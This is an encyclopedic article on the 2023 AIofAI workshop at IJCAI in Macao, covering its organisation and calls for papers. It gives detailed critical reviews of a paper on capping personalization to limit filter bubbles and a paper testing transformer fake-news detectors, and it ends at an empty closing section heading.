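# AIofAI 2023: the third workshop on Adverse Impacts and Collateral Effects of AI Technologies, IJCAI, Macao

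## How the workshop was organised and what changed from 2022

AIofAI 2023 (also written AiOfAi), the 3rd Workshop on Adverse Impacts and Collateral Effects of Artificial Intelligence Technologies, was a one-day academic workshop on the harms, misuse and side effects of AI. It met in Macao on 21 August 2023, alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Computer scientists Esma Aïmeur of the Université de Montréal and Nicolás E. Díaz Ferreyra of Hamburg University of Technology ran it. The proceedings contain six papers in 40 pages, and the papers use very different methods. One analyses a mathematical model of recommendation and another tests fake news detectors. The other four are shorter pieces on a fringe social network, medical AI, conversational copies of real people, and the part AI plays in misinformation.

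IJCAI is a general AI research conference that dates back to 1969, according to *IJCAI 2023* (2023), a page by Sony, a sponsor. The 32nd conference ran in Macao from 19 to 25 August. It had nine invited plenary talks, a main track of research papers and two special tracks, one on AI for good and one on AI and the arts, according to AIhub's *What's on the programme at #IJCAI2023?* (2023). It also included workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject whose organisers do most of the work themselves. The Web Conference, which later hosted AIofAI, makes workshop organisers responsible for their own reviewing and publicity in its *Call for Workshops*. AIofAI worked in much the same way at IJCAI, with its own call for papers and committee of reviewers, so a paper at the workshop had not passed the selection for IJCAI's main track.

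IJCAI's *Workshops* (2023) lists 29 workshops and four symposia over three days. Thirteen other workshops ran on 21 August, the same day as AIofAI. One was a joint workshop on AI safety and safe reinforcement learning, whose first-named organiser, Gabriel Pedroza, also sat on AIofAI's committee. Another dealt with ethics and trust in human-AI collaboration. Researchers with a paper on the dangers of AI could present it at several workshops that week, which may partly explain why the AIofAI volume is so thin.

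The papers appeared in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series of citable computer science workshop papers. CEUR leaves peer review to each volume's editors, so the strictness of review depends on the workshop. Díaz Ferreyra submitted the Macao volume in November 2023, and CEUR published it on 15 December, nearly four months after the meeting.

### From Montréal to Macao

The series began with a meeting on 19 August 2021, attached to IJCAI 2021 in Montréal. *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Adverse Impacts and Collateral Effects* (Aïmeur, Díaz Ferreyra and Hage, 2021) collects its papers. The third editor, Hicham Hage, is a computer scientist at Notre Dame University – Louaize in Lebanon. The 2021 programme had keynotes by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the philosopher Carissa Véliz and the computer scientist Julita Vassileva, seven contributed papers, four invited ones, and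 a closing panel that included Yoshua Bengio.

The second workshop was part of IJCAI 2022 in Vienna. Its preface, *2nd Workshop on Adverse Impacts and Collateral Effects of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Aïmeur, Díaz Ferreyra and Hage, 2022), has the phrase "This 1st Workshop" in its statement of objectives, probably left over from the previous year's text. The Montréal proceedings confirm that Vienna was the second edition and Macao the third.

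The sources also disagree on the date in Macao. ISPR's *Call* (2023), posted on 3 May on a site for research on presence, gives 19–21 August, and the submission page from AiOfAi (2023) gives 19–20 August. But *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Adverse Impacts and Collateral Effects* (Aïmeur and Díaz Ferreyra, 2023) gives only 21 August, and IJCAI's list has a full-day session on that date. IJCAI held workshops on all three days, so the longer ranges most likely date from before the organisers knew their slot.

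### The 2023 call

The organisers asked for work on how far AI can serve deceptive or malicious purposes, whether or not anyone intends it to, and on what can be done in response. On the workshop's website, AiOfAi (2023) sorted the topics into four groups:

- Hazardous applications: deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images of real people), fake news and misinformation, online deception, malicious personalization, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.
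- Adverse impacts: privacy and security breaches, backfire effects, ethical conflicts, guidelines for mitigation, and methods of risk assessment.
- Responsible AI: case studies and best practices for trustworthy systems.
- Generative AI tools: ChatGPT, the music composer AIVA, the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and the drawing aid AutoDraw.

Unlike the other groups, the generative AI group is a list of products with no question about them. Authors had to work out for themselves what the organisers wanted to know about ChatGPT or DALL-E.

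Several of the papers depend on the distinction between misinformation, disinformation and mal-information. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Mal-information is content that someone spreads to do harm, and it may be true, as when a person posts a stranger's home address to invite harassment. Many writers, however, use "misinformation" only for errors that people pass on in good faith.

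The call also had two special topics, "Crises and AI" and "AI Regulations". For the first, the organisers named the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and noted that technology that can help administer humanitarian aid can also guide a drone that selects and kills human targets. They also included biased news recommenders that polarise public opinion. The second topic concerned the European Commission's draft rules for AI systems, which later became the EU's AI Act. The organisers wanted methods for identifying and assessing risk, which they considered an unsolved problem in applying such rules.

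Authors could submit full technical papers of 10 to 15 pages, short papers or demonstrations of 5 to 9, and position papers of 2 to 3. The submission page gave a simpler scheme, with position papers at 5 to 9 pages. The organisers moved the deadline from 5 to 12 May and the decision date from 1 to 5 June. Three or four members of a 25-person programme committee were to review each submission, knowing who wrote it but remaining anonymous to the authors (single-blind review).

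### Vienna and Macao compared

Most of the 2023 call reused earlier text. The first three topic groups match the Vienna list item for item and are unchanged since AiOfAi's *Call for Papers* (2021). The special topic on regulation is also repeated nearly word for word. The organisers made two real changes. They widened the 2022 special topic on AI in the COVID-19 era, which had focused on pandemic misinformation and inaccurate models for detecting the disease, into the one on crises, and they added the group on generative AI tools.

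The heading for that group was new, and no earlier call had mentioned generative tools by name. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the Vienna and Macao meetings. The subject was less new, because deepfakes, which generative models produce, had been on the list since 2021. The Montréal programme already had one paper presenting a dataset of presidential deepfakes and another on reconstructing training data from language models.

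The organisers also made a smaller change to their explanation of why the workshop was needed. In the 2022 preface they listed biased AI, misinformation, deepfakes and fears of autonomous weapons. In the 2023 announcements they kept misinformation and deepfakes but replaced bias and weapons with privacy and security breaches. Autonomous weapons appeared instead under the crises topic, and bias was mentioned only in the remark about news recommenders. No paper in the Macao volume has fairness as its declared subject, whereas the first paper on the Vienna list was about supposedly fair classifiers.

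Hage, who had helped to organise the first two workshops, had no listed part in the third, either as an organiser or on the programme committee. Aïmeur and Díaz Ferreyra are the only organisers named on IJCAI's list, on the submission page and in the ISPR announcement, so Hage's absence from the title page of the proceedings reflects more than who edited them. The programme committee grew from 16 people to 25. Twelve of the Vienna members stayed on and thirteen joined, three of whom (Vassileva, Bart Knijnenburg and Stefan Stieglitz) had already served in 2021.

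The 2022 workshop in Vienna had two keynotes, both closer in subject to war than to social media. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, of the Sorbonne in Paris, spoke about a technology company that offered Ukraine free facial recognition after Russia's attack. He discussed reports that the tool had helped to humiliate prisoners of war and to send photographs of dead soldiers to their families, but made clear that the reports were unproven. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reviewed almost 15 years of research on robots that deceive, some of it modelled on how squirrels mislead predators about their hoards. Arkin joined the workshop's committee in 2023.

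The Macao programme began at 09:00 with a welcome, followed by a 45-minute keynote titled "Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation". GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The keynote covered generative AI and online content, the two subjects that take up much of the workshop's proceedings.

The workshop had fewer contributed papers than in 2022. For the 2022 workshop in Vienna, the organisers received nine submissions, had three committee members review each, and accepted six, three long and three short, which is not very selective. The Macao volume has four contributed papers and two invited ones. There is no published count of submissions for 2023, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The organisers accepted at least one paper that is not in the volume. The morning programme had a slot for Priyanka Lokhande and three colleagues from the Vishwakarma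 Institute of Technology in India, on detecting fake news with an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text.

The Macao papers differed considerably in subject from those in Vienna the year before. Vienna's six papers covered fair classification, a game in which players write examples to fool false-information detectors, a European checklist for trustworthy AI, the AI strategies of the Nordic countries, nudges that protect privacy, and the risks of crowdsourcing in participatory budgeting. Only the paper on the game concerned misinformation. In Macao, three of the six papers were about false or harmful content, and a fourth was about polarization on social networks. Generative AI appeared in two of the Macao titles and none of the Vienna ones. The special topics drew fewer papers. One Macao paper discussed regulation in healthcare, but neither COVID-19 nor the war appears in any title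 in either volume.

With so few papers, one or two submissions could account for much of this difference. The next edition shows a clearer trend. After skipping 2024 and 2025, the series returned with a fourth workshop at The Web Conference, a large annual meeting on web research. The Web Conference's *Accepted Workshops* lists three prior editions, all at IJCAI. The new call, AiOfAi (2025), focused far more on generative AI. Both special topics were about it, and the main list now included jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), fraud that relies on generative models, and the oversight of AI agents. Privacy breaches, bias, polarization and legal questions remained, alongside conventional security topics such as intrusion detection. Aïmeur was again an organiser, now with Vassileva, Dorsaf Sallami, Rim Ben Salem and Nora Boulahia-Cuppens. They had planned to meet in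 Dubai on 13 and 14 April 2026, but the conference moved to 29 June–3 July, the dates given in The Web Conference's *The ACM Web Conference 2026* (2026). The Web Conference's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists eight papers under the workshop, and SIGWEB's *WWW Companion '26* (2026), the companion proceedings, has a session for it.

### The six papers of 2023

The table follows the order and classification in dblp's *AiOfAi@IJCAI 2023* (2023), a bibliography of computer science.

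| Authors | Type | Length | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsaf Sallami, Ahmed Gueddiche, Esma Aïmeur | Regular | 11 pages | From Hype to Reality (on language models as fake news detectors) |
| Christian Borgs, Jennifer T. Chayes, Christian Ikeokwu, Ellen Vitercik | Regular | 10 pages | Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks |
| Florian Barbaro, Andy Skumanich | Short | 5 pages | On the Importance to Study Fringe Social Networks… (on Gab, generative AI and mal-information) |
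| Retno Larasati | Short | 6 pages | AI in Healthcare: Impacts, Risks and Regulation to Mitigate Adverse Impacts |
| Shahan Mehtab Iqbal, Matias Volonte, Bart P. Knijnenburg, Nina C. Hubig | Invited | 3 pages | A GPT-based Practical Architecture for Conversational Human Digital Twins |
| Claudia Baptista Claros, Kimiz Dalkir | Invited | 5 pages | The Role of AI in the Misinformation Ecosystem: Virtuous or Vicious? |

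The two regular papers take up 21 of the 40 pages and are the only papers long enough to set out a proof or an experiment in any detail.

Several authors also helped run the workshop. Aïmeur, one of the two organisers, co-wrote a regular paper whose first author, Sallami, was the publicity chair. Knijnenburg, a member of the programme committee, co-wrote one of the invited papers. Dalkir, who co-wrote the other, had been on the committee in 2022. There was similar overlap at the 2022 workshop in Vienna, where Aïmeur and Hage co-wrote the paper on privacy nudges and the committee member Juan Carlos Nieves co-wrote the one on Nordic strategies.

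This kind of overlap is common at small workshops, where the people who know a subject well enough to review it are often the ones who write about it. It matters somewhat more under single-blind review, because a committee member can see when a paper is by an organiser. The 2023 call has no rule on submissions from organisers. None of this counts against the papers' results, but acceptance at AIofAI is weak evidence of their quality, so readers have to judge each paper on its data and arguments.

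## A mathematical model: limiting filter bubbles in recommender systems

*Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, one of the two regular papers, is almost entirely mathematics. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues ask how a platform could keep personalizing its recommendations without trapping users in filter bubbles, where they see almost only the kind of content they already prefer. They propose a limit on personalization and prove how well a platform can learn its users' tastes within that limit. The proofs concern what users see, not whether more varied content makes them less polarized. Field experiments on that question have had mixed results.

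### The model

A platform has n users and k categories of content, such as sports, fashion, left-leaning news and right-leaning news. In each of T rounds, it picks one category for each user and earns a reward between 0 and 1, which could represent engagement or advertising revenue. Each user has an average reward for each category, which the platform can learn only by showing content and recording the response.

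This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts must divide the plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best. The platform faces one such problem per user, with the categories as the machines.

A standard bandit algorithm tries every category and then increasingly favours the one with the highest average reward. Suppose a user's average reward is 0.6 for left-leaning news and 0.5 for right-leaning news. The algorithm will eventually show that user left-leaning news almost every time, although the user likes the other kind nearly as much. A slight preference is therefore enough to produce a filter bubble, even if nobody at the platform wants one.

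### Who bears the cost of variety

A naive rule for limiting filter bubbles keeps everyone's feed close to the average. The probability that a user sees a category may differ by at most Δ from the average probability across all users. Borgs and colleagues show that this rule leads to a "tyranny of the majority", in which only people with minority tastes are made worse off.

In an example with 100 users, 70 like only category A, 30 like only category B, and Δ = 0.35. With full personalization, the average user sees A 70% of the time and the minority never sees it, which breaks the rule. The platform has to bring the two groups closer together, either by showing some B to the majority, which loses reward from 70 people, or by showing some A to the minority, which loses reward from only 30. A platform that maximizes total reward therefore shows the majority only A and the minority half A and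 half B.

Borgs and colleagues replace this rule with a personalization cap, γ, a number from 0 to 1. Each user must see each category with at least γ times its average probability across all users. At γ = 0 the platform can personalize completely, and at γ = 1 everyone gets the same mix. The platform can no longer comply by changing only the minority's feed. If the minority sees any B, the average for B is above zero, so the majority must see some too. With γ = 0.5 in the same example, the majority sees 15% B and the minority 35% A.

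| Rule | Majority (70 users) sees | Minority (30 users) sees | Unwanted items per round, majority | Unwanted items per round, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% A | 100% B | 0 | 0 |
| Naive, Δ = 0.35 | 100% A | 50% A, 50% B | 0 | 15 |
| Cap, γ = 0.5 | 85% A, 15% B | 35% A, 65% B | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The two settings are not equally strict, so the totals of 15 and 21 do not show which rule makes users give up less overall, only how the loss is divided between the groups. Under the cap, the two groups give up the same amount in total, and the formulas give that result for any split between the groups as long as γ is at most ½. Each member of the minority still sees more than twice as much unwanted content as each member of the majority, because fewer people share the minority's half of the loss.

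The limit of ½ matters because a strict cap can bring back the problem that a moderate one solves. The cap sets no minimum for a category that nobody sees. Borgs and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the platform never has to show people something that no one wants. They contrast it with a 2019 proposal by Elisa Celis and colleagues, in which a regulator would set upper and lower limits for every category and so decide how much fashion or world news people should get. But without a minimum, the platform can also drop B altogether. In the example, the balanced solution earns 100 − 42γ per round and showing everyone only A earns 70. Above a γ of about 0.71, the platform therefore does best by showing only A, and the minority gets nothing it likes.

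The paper also has two softer versions. In the first, the platform may exceed the cap but pays a penalty equal to a rate η times the amount by which each user's feed falls short in each category. The platform will then personalize beyond the cap whenever doing so earns more than the penalty.

Both the cap and this penalty depend on the true probabilities inside the recommender, which an outside auditor may be unable to see. In the other soft version, the auditor has only a record of what each user saw and applies a single penalty after all T rounds. The auditor could learn very little from one round, which contains only one item per user. The delay complicates the analysis because the platform's best strategy may now depend on what it has already shown. For instance, it could personalize more or less as the running totals change. Borgs and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed for the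 ordinary penalty still does nearly as well as the best strategy that adapts in this way.

### The cost of learning

Regret is how much less reward a learning algorithm gets than the best permitted policy. Here the benchmark is a platform that has full information about every user's tastes from the start and is subject to the same cap, so regret doesn't include the reward lost because of the cap.

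The algorithms are variants of Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard bandit method. For each category, UCB takes the average reward so far and adds a margin for uncertainty, which is large when the category has had few trials. It picks the category with the highest sum. Borgs and colleagues run one copy per user and choose all the users' mixes jointly to satisfy the cap.

For γ below 1, regret is at most about n√(kT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of users, k the number of categories and T the number of rounds. At γ = 1, a different variant reduces this to about √(nkT), which grows only with the square root of the number of users. With 10,000 users, the second bound is 100 times smaller. In both cases total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The penalty version also has a bound of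 about n√(kT), and the auditor's version adds a term of ηnk(1+γ)/√T.

In the full version, posted in May 2023, Borgs and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. There are two lower bounds, each of which holds for the worst possible set of user tastes:

- With two categories, more than 100 users, at least four rounds and γ ≤ ½, regret is at least n√T/900.
- With any number of categories from two up and any γ, regret is at least √(nT(k−1))/(16e), where e ≈ 2.718, provided that T is at least 7(k−1)/n.

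For the first bound, they choose each user's favourite category by coin flip and make it better than the other by only √(1/(8T)), a difference too small for any algorithm to detect reliably in T rounds. One user's tastes also give no information about another's, so the platform makes separate mistakes for each user, and the losses grow with n. The upper and lower bounds are close but do not fully match, because the paper proves the stronger lower bound only for two categories.

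A tighter cap leaves the platform fewer options, but regret still falls as γ rises because the cap also applies to the benchmark and lowers its reward by more than the platform's. The learning problem is also simpler at γ = 1. Every user gets the same mix, so the platform only has to find the category with the highest total reward, and every user's response helps it do so. Low regret does not mean that users are better off. In the example with 100 users, the benchmark earns 100 per round at γ = 0, 79 at γ = 0.5 and 70 at γ = 1.

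### The test on film ratings

Borgs and colleagues tried the cap on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. They picked 58 users at random, averaged each user's ratings in each of 18 genres, and used the results as the average rewards. They calculated the best policy for different values of γ. Because the experiment treats users' tastes as known, it shows how the cap affects recommendations but does not test the learning algorithms.

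To simulate a polarized society, the researchers compared fans of romance with fans of thrillers. The two groups' recommendations became identical only near γ = 0.9. For fans of horror and fans of thrillers, whose tastes are closer, this happened near γ = 0.6. People with similar tastes lose little from a common feed, so the platform gives up personalization at a lower γ.

With γ = 1, the platform kept personalizing for romance and thriller fans and accepted the penalty until η reached about 0.2, when complying became the better option. Raising the penalty above about 0.4 made no difference at any γ.

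Users lost little utility, measured by their own ratings. The loss was greater for the romance and thriller fans than for the horror and thriller fans, and greater still across all 18 genres, though Borgs and colleagues still call it minimal. The cap probably reduces utility by more than this, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Someone who hates horror may have rated only the one horror film that appealed to them. The authors note that film bubbles are likely to be less harmful than political ones, and that the reward in their model could be either the platform's profit or the users' enjoyment, which may diverge.

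### Does more varied content reduce polarization?

The model does not measure polarization, although the word is in the paper's title. Users in the model have fixed tastes and no opinions about one another. Borgs and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that feedback loops in recommendation increase polarization, and infer that breaking up filter bubbles should reduce it.

The first part of that reasoning is less secure than they suggest. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, some participants got recommendations mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got an even split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect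 on their attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so years in a filter bubble could still have considerable effects.

A study in the paper's own reference list poses a problem for the second part. Borgs and colleagues cite *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) as one of several examples of research on opinion dynamics, but do not discuss its result. Bail and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Republicans assigned to the liberal bot became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and the estimate was 0.60 points for those who paid the closest attention. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not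 statistically significant.

This result is more a warning than a refutation. The researchers could not identify the cause of the backfire, which may have been the prominence of the accounts or simply seeing more politics. Backfire is also not a general rule, as *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that such "boomerang effects" are scarce. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment, in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization (hostility towards the other party and its supporters).

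The closest test of the cap's basic idea on real feeds took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, changed measurably. The large sample made the estimates precise, so a large effect over that period is unlikely.

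A more recent experiment found a small benefit. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms against the platforms' own, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer".

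One of the five algorithms resembles the cap. It added news from 95 credible and ideologically diverse sources, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. This gives some support to Borgs and colleagues, but the researchers had selected the sources for quality, whereas under the cap a recommender would show whatever other users like. Users in this group also reported worse experiences, a drawback that does not show up in the MovieLens test. Two other algorithms replaced political posts, one with posts that challenge stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. Neither had a significant effect on its own.

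The tone of the content may matter more than its variety. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, varying how many posts they saw that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. According to their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. In the study by Stray and colleagues, promoting constructive posts had a significant effect only when toxic posts were also demoted. However, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

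Changing a feed may also do little to undo its past effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction. A cap introduced after years of personalization could likewise have little effect, since users would keep the accounts they had found and the opinions they had formed.

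Newer mathematical models that allow opinions to change suggest why the results vary. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), varied exposure heals divisions if people move towards the views they encounter, but can deepen them if people recoil. The model's parameters do not come from data, so it cannot show which reaction is more common. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) includes a minimum-exposure rule similar in spirit to the cap, but warns that groups can still drift apart when friends reinforce one another's opinions.

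Borgs and colleagues also note that their cap does not distinguish a protected minority from a hate group or a group of trolls. If 5 users in 100 like only hateful content and the other 95 like only something else, a cap of γ = 0.5 makes hateful content 2.5% of everyone else's feed. For a person who sees 158 posts a day, the average in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, that is about four hateful posts daily. Borgs and colleagues suggest that the cap or penalty could depend non-linearly on a group's size, so that very small groups have less influence on other people's feeds. But size is a poor guide to whether content is hateful, and a rule that shuts out a small hate group would also shut out a small minority that the cap is supposed to help.

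## A controlled test: how well language models detected fake news

In the workshop's other regular paper, *From Hype to Reality*, Sallami, Gueddiche and Aïmeur (2023) trained six language models to tell fake news from real news in four languages, then tried to fool one of them. All six scored 99% or 100% on English, but none scored above 77% on Arabic or 70% on Spanish. Small changes of wording cut one model's accuracy on English to less than a third. Some of the published numbers cannot be right, and later work on the same English dataset suggests that a near-perfect score on it is little evidence that a model can tell truth from falsehood.

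The paper's subtitle is "Revealing the Accuracy and Robustness of Transformer-Based Models for Fake News Detection" in the PDF and "Transformer-Based Models for Fake News Detection Performance and Robustness Revealed" in dblp.

### From language model to fake news detector

All six models are transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits a text into words or parts of words and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists with information from the rest of the text, giving more weight to the parts most relevant to the word being updated. Transformers first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, for example, learned by predicting words hidden from it, and GPT-2 by predicting the next word.

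To turn a language model into a classifier, researchers add a final layer that outputs a score for "fake" and a score for "real", then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled articles. After each batch of articles, the training algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Sallami and colleagues made five passes through each training set, in batches of eight articles. The resulting classifier uses only an article's text and looks nothing up, so it depends heavily on differences in wording between the fake and real articles it was trained on.

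Besides BERT and GPT-2, the researchers tested RoBERTa, which is BERT trained for longer and with a modified process, and DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT. The other two models were XLNet, which learned to predict words in many different orders, and GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

They used four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all articles that the classifier labels correctly.
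- Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that really are fake.
- Recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). It always lies between the two, closer to the lower one.

BERT's results on Spanish show why accuracy is not enough. Its accuracy was 62%, and its precision was 82%, so when it flagged an article as fake it was usually right. But it missed more than two thirds of the fake news, with a recall of only 31% and an F1 of 45%.

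### The results and their errors

The table gives the size of each dataset and the accuracy of each model, in per cent.

| Language | Training items | Test items | Share fake | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | XLNet | GPT-J | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35,918 | 8,980 | 52% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese | 1,683 | 421 | 16% | 99 | 98 | 99 | 56 | 55 | 61 |
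| Arabic | 64,000 | 16,000 | 50% | 68 | 69 | 77 | 57 | 55 | 61 |
| Spanish | 676 | 572 | 50% | 62 | 66 | 70 | 57 | 50 | 55 |

The Chinese scores of XLNet, GPT-J and GPT-2 are suspicious. Only 16% of the Chinese items are fake, so a program that always answered "real" would score about 84%, far more than any of these three. A badly trained model could do worse, but the precision and recall in these rows are possible only if about half the test items are fake.

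The Arabic test set does fit that description. GPT-J and GPT-2 each have exactly the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on Chinese as on Arabic, and XLNet's four scores are identical on Arabic and Spanish. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. Most likely, someone copied results into the wrong rows.

RoBERTa's Arabic results contain a different error. The table gives an F1 of 66%, which is impossible because F1 must lie between precision (46%) and recall (51%). Those two figures would give an F1 of about 48% and an accuracy of about 46%, but the table lists an accuracy of 69%.

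The text also contradicts the table. Sallami and colleagues call XLNet the best model on the Chinese dataset, after already naming BERT as the best. The table lists XLNet's score on that dataset as 56%.

The results for BERT and DistilBERT are at least consistent with the dataset sizes, as are RoBERTa's outside Arabic. They support the finding that accuracy varies greatly between datasets. The comparison between the BERT family and the other three models is unreliable outside English. Smaller differences are also uncertain. With 572 Spanish test items, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, as large as DistilBERT's lead over RoBERTa.

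### What 99% on English measures

The English dataset, known as ISOT or as Kaggle, after the data-sharing site, combines real articles from the news agency Reuters with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore do very well by recognising the publisher. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Each article also has a subject label. The real and fake articles have no labels in common, so a classifier given only this label got every answer right.

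Removing these clues made little difference. When Verma took out the agency's name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles, the F1 score (from 0 to 1) of a simple classifier based on word frequencies fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after the 1,000 most telling words were removed as well. The remaining clues came from house style. The real articles had attributions and weekday datelines, while the fake ones had more references to videos and image credits.

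Sallami and colleagues do not say whether they removed the agency's name. They seem to have kept the duplicates, since their training and test sets total 44,898 articles, the whole dataset. In a similar split, Verma found that 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, which reached an F1 of 0.999 on a random split of the English data. When the test articles came from different subject categories than the training articles, its F1 dropped to 0.26 because it labelled almost everything fake. Part of the drop came from a change in the proportion of fake articles, which was only 12% in the new test set. With the original proportion restored, DistilBERT scored 0.69 and the best simple classifier scored 0.94. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, had apparently learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly, which improved its results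 on familiar material but made them worse elsewhere.

Verma then tested three classifiers trained on the English dataset, including DistilBERT, on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All three did worse than a program that always answers "real". The statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the failure. Even so, the 99% score that Sallami and colleagues report applies only to the English dataset and is little evidence of how DistilBERT would do on news from elsewhere.

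### Did language make the difference?

Testing four languages was worthwhile because most research in the field is on English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation and describes 72% of them as English-only.

Neither language nor dataset size alone explains the differences in scores. Sallami and colleagues conclude that language affects performance, and suggest that models do best on English because developers have concentrated on it, but BERT scored 99% on Chinese after training on fewer than 1,700 items. They also attribute the low scores on Spanish to its small dataset, but the best model reached only 77% on Arabic, which had the largest dataset of the four.

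The datasets also differ in topic, since the Chinese one is entirely about COVID-19. The models differ too, as the researchers used a Chinese version of BERT for Chinese but found no established XLNet model for Spanish and relied on one trained on another language. Arabic may well be harder for other reasons. *Fake news detection*, a review focused on Arabic, mentions complex grammar, varied dialects and a shortage of labelled data. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors.

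The training settings may also have limited the Spanish models' performance. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model, rose gradually over the first 500 batches. Five passes through the 676 Spanish items, in batches of eight, would take only about 425 batches. If the researchers used the same settings for every dataset, as the paper implies, training on Spanish ended before the learning rate reached its peak.

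A newer experiment better isolates the effect of language. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave claims and relevant evidence to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It rejected 80% of false claims in English, but only 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. When the Greek and Romanian claims were machine-translated into English, the figures rose to 64% and 51%. The claims themselves were the same, so differences in topic cannot explain the improvement. However, the model could also answer that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting, and Shah counted both answers as wrong. Some of the gap may therefore reflect greater caution in Greek and Romanian.

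The handicap also depends on the model. In tests on financial misinformation, *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models did about as well in Greek and Bengali as in English and Chinese. Llama and Mistral models did noticeably worse in Greek and Bengali.

### The robustness test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, roughly keeping its meaning, to make a classifier get it wrong. A person spreading fake news could use one to get past a filter. Sallami and colleagues applied two automated word-replacement methods to items from the English dataset and tested whether DistilBERT changed its answer. They report that its accuracy fell from 99% to 31.73% with one method and 20.66% with the other. On average, the methods changed about a quarter of the words.

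The starting accuracy of 99% does not fit the other numbers. The first method succeeded 1,730 times and failed 896 times, and the second succeeded 2,036 times and failed 590 times. Both pairs add up to 2,626, presumably the number of items that DistilBERT labelled correctly before the attack. If accuracy under attack means failed attacks divided by all items, there were between 2,800 and 2,900 items, about a third of the test set, and the starting accuracy was 92–93%.

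One possible reason is that the researchers attacked headlines instead of whole articles. The average input had 11.7 words, and Verma's simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 on titles alone, close to the implied starting accuracy. But the paper's example is several sentences long, so this is a guess.

That example also raises doubts about how well the changes preserved meaning. In one altered version, "Manhattan" became "Harlem", which changes a fact, and "law firms" became "legislature company", which barely makes sense. The paper reports no check by human readers, so it is unclear how many of the altered items would still pass as the same story.

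Even from a starting point of 92%, the drop is large enough to show that this classifier was easy to fool. Sallami and colleagues conclude that transformers in general are vulnerable, although they report attacks on only one model and one dataset. The dataset matters because a classifier that relies on house style may be especially sensitive to changes of wording, and one trained on more varied news might be harder to fool. They planned to try adversarial training next, which adds altered examples to the training data.

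### Detection in 2025 and 2026

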